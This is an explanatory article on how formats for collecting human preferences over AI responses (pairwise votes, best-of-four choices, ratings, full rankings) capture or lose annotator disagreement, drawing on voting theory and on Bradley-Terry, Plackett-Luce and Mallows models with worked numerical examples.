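# What ranking many candidate responses reveals about annotator disagreement and value pluralism

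## How do people compare AI responses, and what counts as disagreement?

Companies that build language models train them partly on human preferences. A developer shows a person (the annotator) two or more answers (the candidate responses) to the same prompt and asks which is better. Training on enough of these judgments can steer a model towards the kind of answer people tend to prefer. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert explains that asking for comparisons is practical because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one themselves.

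Annotators often disagree, and developers have mostly treated the disagreement as noise, taking a majority vote or hiring only one annotator per item so that it never shows up. Some of it is noise, but some arises because people want different things from an AI system. Whether anyone can identify those differences in the data afterwards depends a good deal on how the developer asked the question.

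### One prompt, four responses

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, describe a study in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of up to 20 contested prompts. One of the prompts was "would universal basic income help the us economy?" Suppose, for illustration, that the four candidate responses are:

- a: the arguments on both sides, with no conclusion
- b: the results of pilot schemes, with figures
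- c: a case that a basic income would help
- d: a case that it would hurt, because fewer people would work

Take an annotator who cares most about evidence and dislikes being lectured. Her answer depends on the format.

| Format | What she returns | Pairs covered, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice between a and c | a | 1 |
| Choice of the best of four | b | 3 |
| Rating of each response, 1 to 7 | a 6, b 6, c 3, d 2 | 6, one of them a tie |
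| Full ranking | bacd | 6 |

Her choice of b as the best of four puts b above each of the others but doesn't show how she would order a, c and d. Ratings show order and also roughly how far apart the responses are (d is well below a), provided that a 6 means the same thing to her throughout the afternoon. They are harder to compare across people, since one annotator's 6 may be another's 4. She can consistently rate a and b equally yet rank b first if the ranking doesn't allow ties, because she had to put one of them first.

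A ranking of four responses, written here as a string of letters from best to worst, covers all six pairs in one task, though the annotator need not have compared each pair directly. Inferring "b over c" from bacd relies on transitivity, the property that a person who prefers b to a and a to c also prefers b to c. Every strict ranking is transitive by construction, but a person who judges the same pairs one at a time can violate transitivity.

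### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers use such data to train a model in two main ways. In the older one, they first fit a reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number for a prompt and a response. They adjust it until preferred responses tend to score above rejected ones, commonly under the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. They then train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removed the separate reward model. Its method, DPO, trains the language model itself to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, with larger adjustments for pairs that it currently has in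 the wrong order. DPO still scores responses implicitly, by how much more probable each has become than it was under the original model.

Both routes normally train on pairs of responses, although Rafailov and colleagues also derive a version for longer rankings using the Plackett-Luce model, an extension of Bradley-Terry. A standard training example contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, but not the annotator's identity. If half the annotators love response c and half hate it, training still assigns it a single score.

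### InstructGPT

The classic example of ranking is InstructGPT, a 2022 family of OpenAI models described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired about 40 contractors and showed them four to nine responses per prompt. A contractor first rated each response from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for problems such as harmful advice, then ranked them all. The instructions encouraged ties when two responses seemed about equally good. Each contractor therefore gave both ratings and a ranking, which is more than most public datasets offer today.

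The team used rankings to collect comparisons quickly. Ranking four responses yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, and the team trained on all of them. At first they shuffled the pairs from all tasks together. The reward model then overfitted after a single pass (it fitted its training examples too closely and did worse on new ones), because pairs from the same ranking are strongly correlated and each response appears in several of them. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step prevented the overfitting. The paper thus treats the link between one person's answers as an engineering problem. Training still minimised an average over separate pairs, which did not record that the person who preferred b to a had also preferred a to c.

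The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (± 1.5 points). A second group, who had not taken OpenAI's screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call these rates quite high, and the rates are similar to the 73% agreement among researchers in OpenAI's earlier work on summaries. But two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time, and a single percentage doesn't show why people disagreed in the remaining cases.

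In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest, but about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons with each other. The higher agreement after discussion suggests that disagreement came more from misreading and haste than from settled differences. But colleagues who talk may also simply converge, and people's values don't divide very sharply over which of two summaries is better.

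### Formats in use now

Most human preference data today is collected by asking people to compare pairs of responses. Lambert describes a graded scale as the most common technique, for example five points running from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Some early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, and the developers then reduced the answers to a win or loss for training. ChatGPT has shown users two responses side by side, and Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous models, has also offered a tie option. The large laboratories' internal practices are harder to establish. Lambert wrote in 2026 that no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how it was collected, and that outsiders do not know the balance of human and AI judgments behind the latest models.

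Public datasets vary more. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of the 10,461 pairs in MultiPref on a five-point scale, and the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items. This rate isn't directly comparable to InstructGPT's, because people have more ways to disagree when a tie is one of the answers. In Nvidia's HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response, and *Diverging Preferences* (2024) derived preferences from the gaps between scores. Few datasets have several annotators per item and preserve their individual answers. PRISM has 1,500 participants, but only one per conversation, so no two people judged the same item.

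*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, in which annotators choose the best of four responses. The dataset holds 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries, and at least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts. Because responses drawn from a model in the ordinary way tend to resemble one another, the researchers prompted the model to write responses reflecting different values. In any comparison format, an annotator who would have preferred a traditionalist answer cannot show it if all the responses are secular.

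Full rankings of contested responses are rare. One exception is the study behind CoVal, which OpenAI first reported in *Collective alignment* (2025). The company compared participants' rankings with those of a model applying OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. People and the model agreed about 80% of the time, and OpenAI used some of the disagreements to revise the Model Spec.

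Studies handle ties differently, which affects what can count as disagreement. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) released 6,858 votes from Arena on competing websites after deleting every tie. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) required annotators to pick one of two reports and relied on a majority of three or more people to resolve any remaining ambiguity. An annotator who thought neither report was better would still have been recorded as preferring one.

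### Five things that look like disagreement

Suppose a dataset contains one judgment that puts a over c and another, stated or implied, that puts c over a. Any of these could be the reason:

- A slip: an annotator meant to choose a and clicked on c.
- An unstable judgment: the same annotator picks a on Monday and c on Thursday, having learned nothing in between.
- An intransitive preference: she prefers a to b for its balance, b to c for its evidence, and c to a because c at least answers the question.
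- A lasting difference between people: one annotator picks the balanced response every time, and another picks the straight answer every time.
- No better response: an annotator sees nothing to choose between a and c, has no button for that, and picks one.

Error probably explains less disagreement than developers have tended to assume. *Diverging Preferences* found diverging judgments on about 39% of MultiPref's pairs. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025), which draws on the same line of work, attributes fewer than a quarter of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to pure error, meaning carelessness, misunderstood instructions or faults in the interface. The rest are not necessarily differences of value, because reading an example can suggest why two people might differ over it, but not whether either would give the same answer next week.

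People often disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is tiny, but the figure is close to the rates at which different people agree with each other. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) connects this inconsistency to sixty years of survey research, in which people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. The paper distinguishes people who have no opinion and answer to be cooperative from people who form a preference on the spot, based on whatever considerations come to mind. Answers from the second group still carry some information about what those people care about.

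Differences that might last are easy to find. CoVal's participants ranked four responses and also wrote down what they wanted from a response. On a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include the relevant Islamic context. Neither written criterion could be a misclick, but data from one sitting isn't enough to establish that a difference lasts.

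Even a stable difference between annotators can be ambiguous. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator takes to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both will pass any test of consistency because each applies their own meaning reliably. Whether to call one of them mistaken depends on the purpose of the annotation. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, where everyone is supposed to apply one standard, from descriptive annotation, which aims to record what people believe. InstructGPT's contractors worked under prescriptive rules that changed between phases. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. An annotator who put truthfulness first throughout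 would have been wrong when labelling training data but right in the final evaluations.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that collecting more anonymous forced choices between two responses does not resolve the ambiguity of a split vote. A 50–50 vote between responses a and c could come from a population in which everybody wavers, one with two fixed camps, or one in which nobody has a preference and everybody guesses. A developer might reasonably average the answers in the first case, personalise the model in the second and ask a better question in the third, but the votes look identical in all three.

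Ideally, a developer would know the preference profile, which lists every ranking that people in a population hold and the share who hold each. For the basic-income prompt, it might be 40% bacd, 35% cabd and 25% dabc. The pairwise vote share for a over c, the fraction of people who prefer a to c, is then 65%, but many other profiles would give the same share. Describing a population this way assumes that everyone has a stable, transitive order to report, which isn't true of people whose preferences are circular or change within days.

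Formats, from a pairwise vote to a full ranking, differ in which of the five they can tell apart. A single pairwise vote separates none of them. A full ranking shows which preferences occur together in one person, but an annotator can't use it to report a circular preference, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, because a ranking must run from best to worst.

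## What do full rankings contain that pairwise vote shares lose?

Two populations can split the same way on every pair of responses and still want quite different things. This can happen with just three responses, a, b and c. In population P, half the people rank them abc and the other half rank them cba. In population Q, all six possible orders are equally common.

| | Population P | Population Q |
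|---|---|---|
| Prefer a to b | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer b to c | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer a to c | 50% | 50% |
| Rank a first | 50% | 33% |
| Rank b first | 0% | 33% |
| Rank c first | 50% | 33% |

The pairwise votes tie because every ranking in either population is as common as its reverse, so for each person who puts a over b, another puts b over a. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to either set of votes gives all three responses the same score. But b is everyone's second choice in P, while in Q a third of people rank it first and a third rank it last. A developer who had to pick one response for everybody might reasonably pick b in P as a compromise, but would have no particular reason to pick it in Q. Asking each person which of the three responses is best is enough to tell the populations apart.

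Many other populations would produce the same tied votes, because with three responses, every pairwise vote ties whenever each order is exactly as common as its reverse. Among these populations, b's share of first choices can be anything from zero, as in P, to a half, when half the people rank bac and half rank cab.

### Two camps or ten moderate groups

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger example, in which people rank six language models instead of three responses. It has two profiles, one with two opposed camps and the other with ten equal groups.

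| Profile | Rankings and the share of people who hold each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% abcdef, 40% fedcba |
| 2 | 10% each: abcfde, cbdfea, cdafbe, aebfdc, bedfac, adefcb, adefbc, bcefad, bcefda, acdfeb |

In both Profile 1 and Profile 2, every pairwise vote goes 60–40 to the model whose letter comes earlier in the alphabet. In Profile 2, all ten groups place f fourth, so a beats f in the six groups that rank a in their top three (abcfde, cdafbe, aebfdc, adefcb, adefbc and acdfeb). The same six groups rank a above b. Six groups rank d above e (abcfde, cbdfea, cdafbe, adefcb, adefbc and acdfeb). The other twelve pairs also split 60–40.

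A Bradley-Terry leaderboard therefore lists the models in the order abcdef for both populations. Haghtalab and colleagues imagine users who try only the top three. In Profile 2, every user finds their favourite, which is a for 50%, b for 30% and c for 20%. In Profile 1, 40% of users try the three models they like least and never reach their favourite, f. Haghtalab and colleagues use this contrast to argue for leaderboards that represent large minorities near the top.

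Both profiles are invented, and Profile 2 is especially tidy. They show that populations this different can produce the same pairwise vote shares, but not how often this happens in real populations.

### Counting what goes missing

There are m! ways to order m responses (m × (m−1) × … × 1). The shares in a preference profile add up to 100%, so m! − 1 of them are free to vary. Pairwise voting gives only m(m−1)/2 vote shares, one for each pair.

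| Responses | Free numbers in a profile | Pairwise vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 23 | 6 |
| 6 | 719 | 15 |
| 9 | 362,879 | 36 |

Four responses can be ranked in 24 ways, and because the shares of voters giving each ranking sum to one, 23 of those shares can vary freely. The six pairwise vote shares can't in general determine all 23. Crisman and Orrison (2015), in *Representation Theory of the Symmetric Group in Voting Theory and Game Theory*, describe a "pairs map" that takes a profile (the number of voters giving each ranking) and returns the tally for every pair. Their decomposition implies that the six pairwise shares are independent of one another, so a profile can change in 17 independent ways without changing any of them.

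On the basic-income prompt, two populations can have the same pairwise vote shares but differ on whether anyone ranks the balanced answer first. In the profile suggested earlier, 40% of people rank the responses bacd, 35% cabd and 25% dabc, where a is the balanced answer with no conclusion. Response a beats b with 60% of the vote, c with 65% and d with 75%, but nobody ranks it first. If instead 50% rank them abcd, 15% bacd, 10% cabd and 25% dcba, all six pairwise vote shares stay the same, and half the people rank a first. A developer who saw only the vote shares would conclude in both cases that people want balance, even though everyone in the first population would prefer a more definite answer and they disagree about which one.

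We can infer more about people's full rankings from pairwise vote shares when the votes are lopsided. If 95% of people side with the order abcd on each of the six pairs, then at most 30% (six times 5%) can disagree with it on one or more pairs, so at least 70% hold exactly that ranking. Close votes leave the most uncertainty about the rankings, which is a problem for studying contested prompts, where votes are close.

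Asking for first choices recovers some of what pairwise shares lose. With three responses, it recovers the full distribution of rankings, because two free first-choice shares and three pairwise shares determine all five of the distribution's free numbers. With four responses, the distribution has 23 free numbers, and even asking separate people for the best of every pair, the best of every three and the best of all four would yield at most 6 + 8 + 3 = 17.

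Full rankings of four responses capture all 23 free shares in principle, but those shares have to be estimated from a sample. A thousand people would be enough to estimate them fairly well. If the same number ranked six responses, many of the 720 possible orders would be chosen by one person or none, and a researcher would need to assume some structure to make sense of the data.

### Opposite rankings that cancel

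Saari (1999), in *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes*, worked out what the missing numbers consist of for three alternatives by splitting every profile into four components. The Kernel records only how many people voted. Pairwise votes and all rules that award points by position agree on the Basic component. The Condorcet component affects only pairwise votes, and produces their cycles. The Reversal component changes how many people rank each alternative first or last, but does not affect any pairwise vote.

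P and Q differ only in the Reversal component. Q has 600 people spread evenly over the six orders, 100 in each. Moving the 400 people who rank b first or last into abc and cba, 200 to each, turns Q into P and leaves every pairwise tally at 300–300.

Whether this loss matters depends partly on how the developer wants to use the votes. The Borda count, which gives a response one point for every response ranked below it, needs only pairwise tallies. It is the only rule awarding points by position that can be computed from them alone, according to Saari (2022), in *Connecting Arrow's Theorem, voting theory, and the traveling salesperson problem*. Many of the rules that elect whichever response beats every other head to head also need only pairwise tallies, according to Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025), in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*. Plurality, which counts first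 choices, and instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first choices, need more than pairwise tallies.

Voting rules can pick different winners from the same rankings. In one of Saari's examples, 114 voters rank three alternatives: 33 rank them abc, 25 cab, 25 bac, 17 cba and 14 bca. Alternative a beats each of the others by 58 to 56, b wins the Borda count, and c has the most first choices, with 42. The pairwise tallies are enough to work out the first two results, but not which alternative has the most first choices.

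Saari doesn't regard the Reversal component as much of a loss. He thinks two people with opposite rankings should cancel out, so a voting rule ought to ignore them. Ding and colleagues discuss this as an axiom, Neutral Reversal, under which adding one person who ranks abc and another who ranks cba never changes the result. One can defend the axiom by treating each ballot as a separate contribution, with opposite ballots making opposite contributions. But Ding and colleagues also mention a more holistic view, on which such a pair favours b because neither person ranks it last, and they don't claim to have a decisive argument against this view.

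Ding and colleagues prove that, when everyone submits a full strict ranking, a rule depends only on pairwise margins exactly when it satisfies Neutral Reversal and a second axiom, Preferential Equality. Preferential Equality requires that when two people both rank a response x immediately above a response y, the outcome is the same whichever of them swaps the two. They accept that a rule could treat the two swaps differently if people know their favourite and order the rest at random, because a swap at the top of a ranking is then better evidence than one further down. Annotators who rank four long answers may well rank them this way.

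These arguments are about choosing a winner. If a developer instead wants to know how people disagree, cancelling opposite rankings discards the evidence of two opposed camps, which is what she wants to find.

### Votes that could come from anyone

Pairwise vote shares also don't show whether each voter's preferences formed a ranking. In a third population, half the people could prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, while the other half have the opposite preference on each pair. Every vote would be 50–50, as in P and Q, but nobody's preferences would form a ranking. Saari, in *Connecting and Resolving Sen's and Arrow's Theorems*, argues that this is a general problem with procedures that treat each pair separately, because they produce the same results for transitive voters as for suitably chosen voters with circular preferences.

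Some vote shares do rule out a fully transitive population. A transitive person agrees with at least one and at most two of the statements "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a". If everyone is transitive, the shares of people who agree with each statement must therefore add up to between 100% and 200%. Three shares of 80% add up to 240%, so some of those answers could not have come from a transitive order. Saari shows that every combination of shares within those limits can come from people who are all transitive.

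Knowing only which response wins each pair is even less informative than knowing the vote shares. McGarvey proved in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* (1953) that any pattern of majority results can arise from people with ordinary rankings. To make a beat b among four responses, we can add one person who ranks them abcd and another who ranks them dcab. These two people agree that a is better than b and disagree about the other five pairs, so together they affect only the result between a and b. Repeating this for every pair, with either response chosen as the winner, takes at most m(m−1) people for m responses, or twelve people for four responses.

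The recipe can produce a majority cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. It uses six voters, two for each of the rankings abc, bca and cab, and every pairwise vote goes 4–2. Each voter's ranking is consistent, so a cycle in pairwise data is no evidence that any individual annotator has intransitive preferences. A developer can't infer much from an orderly result either, because in Profile 1 two camps that agree on nothing produce a clean order.

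### Keeping one person's answers together

The loss happens when a developer separates each person's answers from one another, not when people compare responses two at a time. Suppose the people in P and Q each answer just two questions, a against b and b against c, and the developer keeps each person's answers together.

| One person's two answers | Population P | Population Q |
|---|---|---|
| a over b, b over c | 50% | 17% |
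| b over a, c over b | 50% | 17% |
| b over a, b over c | 0% | 33% |
| a over b, c over b | 0% | 33% |

In P, everyone ranks b between a and c. In Q, a third of people rank b above both, and another third rank it below both. Linking each person's answers on b versus a and b versus c therefore distinguishes the two populations, even though nobody compared a with c.

If an annotator's preferences are transitive, her choices on all six pairs of four responses determine her full ranking, provided the data link those choices to her. The annotator who ranked bacd would choose b three times, a twice, c once and d never, so sorting the responses by number of wins restores the order. Linked pairs can also record a circular preference, which a ranking can't.

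A developer can also collect rankings and discard the link, as OpenAI did when it trained InstructGPT's reward model on an average over separate pairs. For any one prompt, the rankings affect that average only through how often annotators placed each response above each of the others. Rankings from P and Q would therefore have had the same effect on the reward model's training.

Linked pairs take more effort to collect than rankings. Comparing every pair among four responses takes six questions, while ranking them takes one task, though a longer one than a single comparison. The gap widens quickly with more responses. If each question is chosen based on earlier answers, five comparisons are always enough to sort four responses. But this method skips the questions whose answers transitivity already implies, which are the ones where a circular preference would have appeared. Haghtalab and colleagues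 also choose questions adaptively for their leaderboard, and they assume outright that a user's answers always match one fixed ranking.

The dataset must also show which answers came from the same person. An anonymous code for each annotator would be enough, but the standard training example has no field for one. The same person must also judge all the pairs. Public voting sites are far from meeting these conditions. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, point out that Arena's January 2024 data had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Even a perfect record of who voted would therefore not give six answers from a typical user. Haghtalab and colleagues also note that Arena often draws a new pair of models for each prompt within a single conversation.

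Aiyer and Shao try to identify the model that benefits users most on average, rather than recover the order. Earlier work had proved that one comparison per user can fail to identify that model, however many users take part, because a large group with a mild preference can outvote a smaller group with a strong one. If each user's answers follow a Bradley-Terry model, strong preferences produce more consistent answers than mild ones, so asking the same person about the same pair several times helps show how strong the preference is. The number of repetitions needed in the worst case grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average benefit between two models, so halving the gap adds roughly a constant number of questions. A single strict ranking would not be enough either, because an annotator returns bacd whether she finds b slightly better than a or far better.

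## What do Plackett-Luce and other ranking models assume?

To describe a population from a sample of rankings, a researcher usually needs a model with far fewer free numbers than the preference profile has. The most common models give each response a single positive weight. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that response a beats response b is a's share of their combined weight:

P(a beats b) = w(a) / (w(a) + w(b))

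Each weight is e raised to the power of a response's reward model score, so the ratio of two weights depends only on the difference between the two scores.

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of such choices. An annotator picks the best response, with each response's chance equal to its share of the total weight, then sets it aside and picks the best of the rest:

P(abc) = w(a) / (w(a) + w(b) + w(c)) × w(b) / (w(b) + w(c))

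With weights of 0.5 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.2 for c, the order abc has probability 0.5 × 0.3/0.5 = 0.30, and the reverse order cba has probability 0.2 × 0.3/0.8 = 0.075. Plackett-Luce is also called rank-ordered logit or exploded logit, according to the manual for the statistics package Stata. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a Plackett-Luce model to rankings of AI responses, computing each response's reward from rubric-based features.

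Under Plackett-Luce, the chance that a ranks above b equals the Bradley-Terry chance that a beats b, as Nguyen and Zhang (2023) note in *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*. In a population that follows the model, pairwise vote shares therefore determine the weights, and the weights determine the share of people who hold each ranking. With three responses, the model has two free parameters, while an unrestricted distribution over rankings has five. With four responses, the counts are three and 23. Rankings would still supply more data per annotator, but they couldn't reveal anything about the population that enough pairwise votes would miss. Fitting a single Plackett-Luce model rules out by assumption the difference between populations such as P and Q.

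Both formulas obey Luce's choice axiom, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Under this axiom, the odds of choosing one response over another do not depend on which other responses are available. With the weights above, people choosing between a and b pick them in the ratio 5 to 3, and the ratio is the same when they choose the best of all three. Researchers often call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but voting theorists use that name for a different condition.

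*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes another way to arrive at the same model. Each response has a fixed appeal plus an independent random amount drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and people choose the response with the highest total. The independence assumption is doubtful, because whatever makes someone like a response will usually make them like a near-copy of it too.

### Near-duplicates

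Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that guesses people's favourite pet. Half the people like dogs and half like cats, so "dog" and "cat" get equal votes. If the chatbot adds a third guess, "feline", cat lovers see no difference between it and "cat" and choose between the two at random, which should give 50% for "dog" and 25% for each of the others. Luce's axiom requires "dog" and "cat" to stay equal, so a model that also rates "cat" and "feline" equally predicts a third of the votes for each guess.

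The weight that a developer would fit to "dog" depends on whether she collected pairwise votes, first choices or full rankings, though it would be the same for all three if the model were right. With "cat" and "feline" each set to a weight of 1, the pairwise votes give "dog" a weight of 1 as well, because they are all evenly split. First choices from the set of three give it a weight of 2, to match its 50% share. Full rankings give it about 0.78 (the positive solution of 2x² + x − 2 = 0), because coming first counts as winning one choice, while coming last counts as losing two.

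Duplicates can even reverse the result. Suppose 60% of people favour one view and 40% another, and two of three responses express the majority view. If the majority splits evenly between its two responses, each gets 30% of first choices and the minority's response gets 40%, so a model fitted to the choices scores the minority's response highest. Xu and colleagues produced this failure in real reward models, using answers to the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?". They used GPT-4 as the annotator, with instructions that led it to choose GPT-4's fuller answers over GPT-3.5's terser ones about 70% of the time. With one answer of each kind per training example, the reward model agreed with the annotator on about 70% of test pairs. With three GPT-4 answers and one from GPT-3.5, its accuracy fell below 50%, because the GPT-4 answers split their 70% into about 23% each, less than the GPT-3.5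 answer's 30%.

Training on pairs, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT's rankings, avoids this failure, but duplicates still have other effects. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that a single Bradley-Terry fit to mixed annotators reproduces each response's average win rate against the others, apart from a correction that keeps scores from growing too large. Adding near-copies of one response therefore changes the scores of the responses it competes with.

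Arena's public votes allow a much larger test, though only on pairs. A single-score model implies that odds multiply along a chain, so if a beats b at 2 to 1 and b beats c at 3 to 1, a must beat c at 6 to 1. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, expected closely related language models to break this rule, because voters would compare near-copies on the few details that differ and favor the better one more often than the scores imply. They found this pattern in 1.8 million votes. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 untied votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Between versions of the same model, votes were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry predicts. Correcting for this hardly changed the leaderboard, since about 89% of votes are between unrelated models.

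Bakshi and colleagues also tested Luce's axiom directly by showing four AI judges sets of three answers. When they pooled the choices over 200 prompts, a near-copy took votes mostly from the answer it resembled. Within individual prompts, the average effect was about a third as large, and its confidence interval included zero. Related models tend to do well and badly on the same prompts, which could produce part of the pooled effect even if the judges obeyed the axiom on every prompt. Similarly, a population of annotators could violate the axiom even if each annotator satisfies it.

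In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) ran a more direct test on Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a list of possible labels for a text. When they added a paraphrase of the strongest wrong label on contested texts, the right label's average probability fell from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas Luce's axiom predicts a fall to about 0.49. The paraphrase took its probability almost entirely from the label it copied. There is less evidence from people ranking near-identical AI responses. In PRISM, where people rated two to four answers on one screen, Bakshi and colleagues found a clear shift for only one pair of models, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

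### Decoys and compromises

Psychologists have tested the axiom on people since the 1970s, mostly with consumer goods, gambles and simple shapes. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment by Tversky and Simonson in which one group chose between a low-price, low-quality camera and a medium one, and split about evenly. A second group could also choose a high-end camera. About half of them took the medium one and a quarter took each of the others, so the odds of medium over low rose from about even to about 2 to 1. Researchers call this the compromise effect. If it carries over to AI responses, a balanced answer on basic income might do better when it appears between two one-sided answers than when it appears beside only one.

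In the attraction effect, the extra option is a decoy that is clearly worse than one of the original options but not clearly worse than the other. Adding it can raise the share of people who choose the option that is clearly better than the decoy. For the basic-income prompt, a decoy might be a sloppier version of response b, with fewer figures, some of them out of date.

This result is harder to explain than the effect of a duplicate. If everybody has a fixed ranking, an added response can take first choices from b but can never give b new ones. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, call this weaker requirement regularity. A mixture of people with different fixed rankings can break Luce's axiom but not regularity. So when a decoy raises an option's share, some people's preferences must depend on the set they see.

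Researchers disagree about how often the attraction effect occurs outside the laboratory. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* cites demonstrations in many kinds of human choice, in animals and in slime mould, but also recent doubts about the effect's robustness in consumer choice. One study that Rath and colleagues discuss used films as options and found no effect. In their own experiments, star-shaped figures produced the effect, but rectangles in the same triangular layout did not. They argue that a decoy works only if its inferiority to one option is much easier to see than its inferiority to the other. Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022), in *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*, also identify pitfalls in a common measure of context effects. Annotators reading four long answers may not notice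 that one dominates another unless the worse answer is an obviously damaged copy.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) gives a rough estimate of how often changing a third response reverses an AI judge's preference between two others. It asked Llama 3 models to judge responses A and B alongside a third, then replaced the third response with a different one. The overall preference between A and B reversed in 7.1% of cases for the larger model and 10.5% for the smaller when the third response came last, and in 13.5% and 17.0% when it came first. Some of those reversals may be ordinary instability, but a developer who collects rankings from AI judges should expect the order of any two responses to depend somewhat on which others are ranked with them.

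### One set of weights for two opposed camps

Even if no annotator is affected by duplicates or decoys, a single Plackett-Luce model can describe a population badly. Take population P again, half abc and half cba. Swapping a and c leaves it unchanged, so the best fit gives those two the same weight. Call that weight 1, and call b's weight x. The model then gives both rankings the same probability:

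P(abc) = P(cba) = 1/(2 + x) × x/(1 + x)

The best fit makes this probability as large as possible. Taking logarithms gives ln x − ln(2 + x) − ln(1 + x), and setting the derivative to zero gives:

1/x = 1/(2 + x) + 1/(1 + x)

Multiplying out gives x² + 3x + 2 = 2x² + 3x, so x² = 2 and b's weight is √2, or about 1.41. The fitted model predicts that people will put b first with probability √2/(2 + √2), or about 41% of the time, although nobody in the population does. The model's two most probable orders are bac and bca, at about 21% each. The two orders that people actually hold get about 17% each.

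The weight of b is a compromise between the two stages of the ranking. The first stage alone would push it towards zero, because b is never chosen first, while the second alone would push it up without limit, because b always wins there. The single weight that best fits both stages is √2.

When the same rankings are split into pairs, one abc ranking and one cba ranking give four comparisons that include b, and b wins two of them. With a and c again at weight 1 and b at weight x, the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of the data) for those four is 2 ln x − 4 ln(1 + x). It is highest where 2/x = 4/(1 + x), which gives x = 1, the equal scores already noted for P. The theorem by Procaccia and colleagues gives the same answer, since every response wins half its comparisons. This fit reproduces every pairwise vote share exactly, so a developer with only pairs would have no evidence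 of a problem.

A developer who trains on the Plackett-Luce weights would train the model to favour b, while one who trains on the pairs would have no reason to favour any of the three. b may be a reasonable compromise, but its high score looks like popularity even though it comes from two camps that each prefer another response. Keeping full rankings doesn't prevent this if the ranking model has only one set of weights. A mixture model, with separate weights for each group, could represent the two camps.

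### Distance from a central order

The Mallows model assumes one central ranking instead of weights, and makes other rankings less probable the further they are from it. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) gives the general form, in which the probability of a ranking is proportional to φ^d. The exponent d is the ranking's distance from the central one, and φ, which is between 0 and 1, controls how widely people's rankings scatter. In the best-known version, d is the number of pairs that the two rankings order differently. The table compares this version with the earlier Plackett-Luce example.

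| Order | Plackett-Luce, weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Mallows, central order abc, φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| abc | 30.0% | 38.1% |
| acb | 20.0% | 19.0% |
| bac | 21.4% | 19.0% |
| bca | 8.6% | 9.5% |
| cab | 12.5% | 9.5% |
| cba | 7.5% | 4.8% |

This Mallows model can't express that a is far better than b but b is only slightly better than c. Its distance counts the pairs that two rankings order differently, so the best fit depends only on pairwise vote shares. For the population split between abc and cba, any central order disagrees with the two camps on three pairs in total, or 1.5 on average, the same as if people ranked at random. The best fit therefore makes all six orders equally likely.

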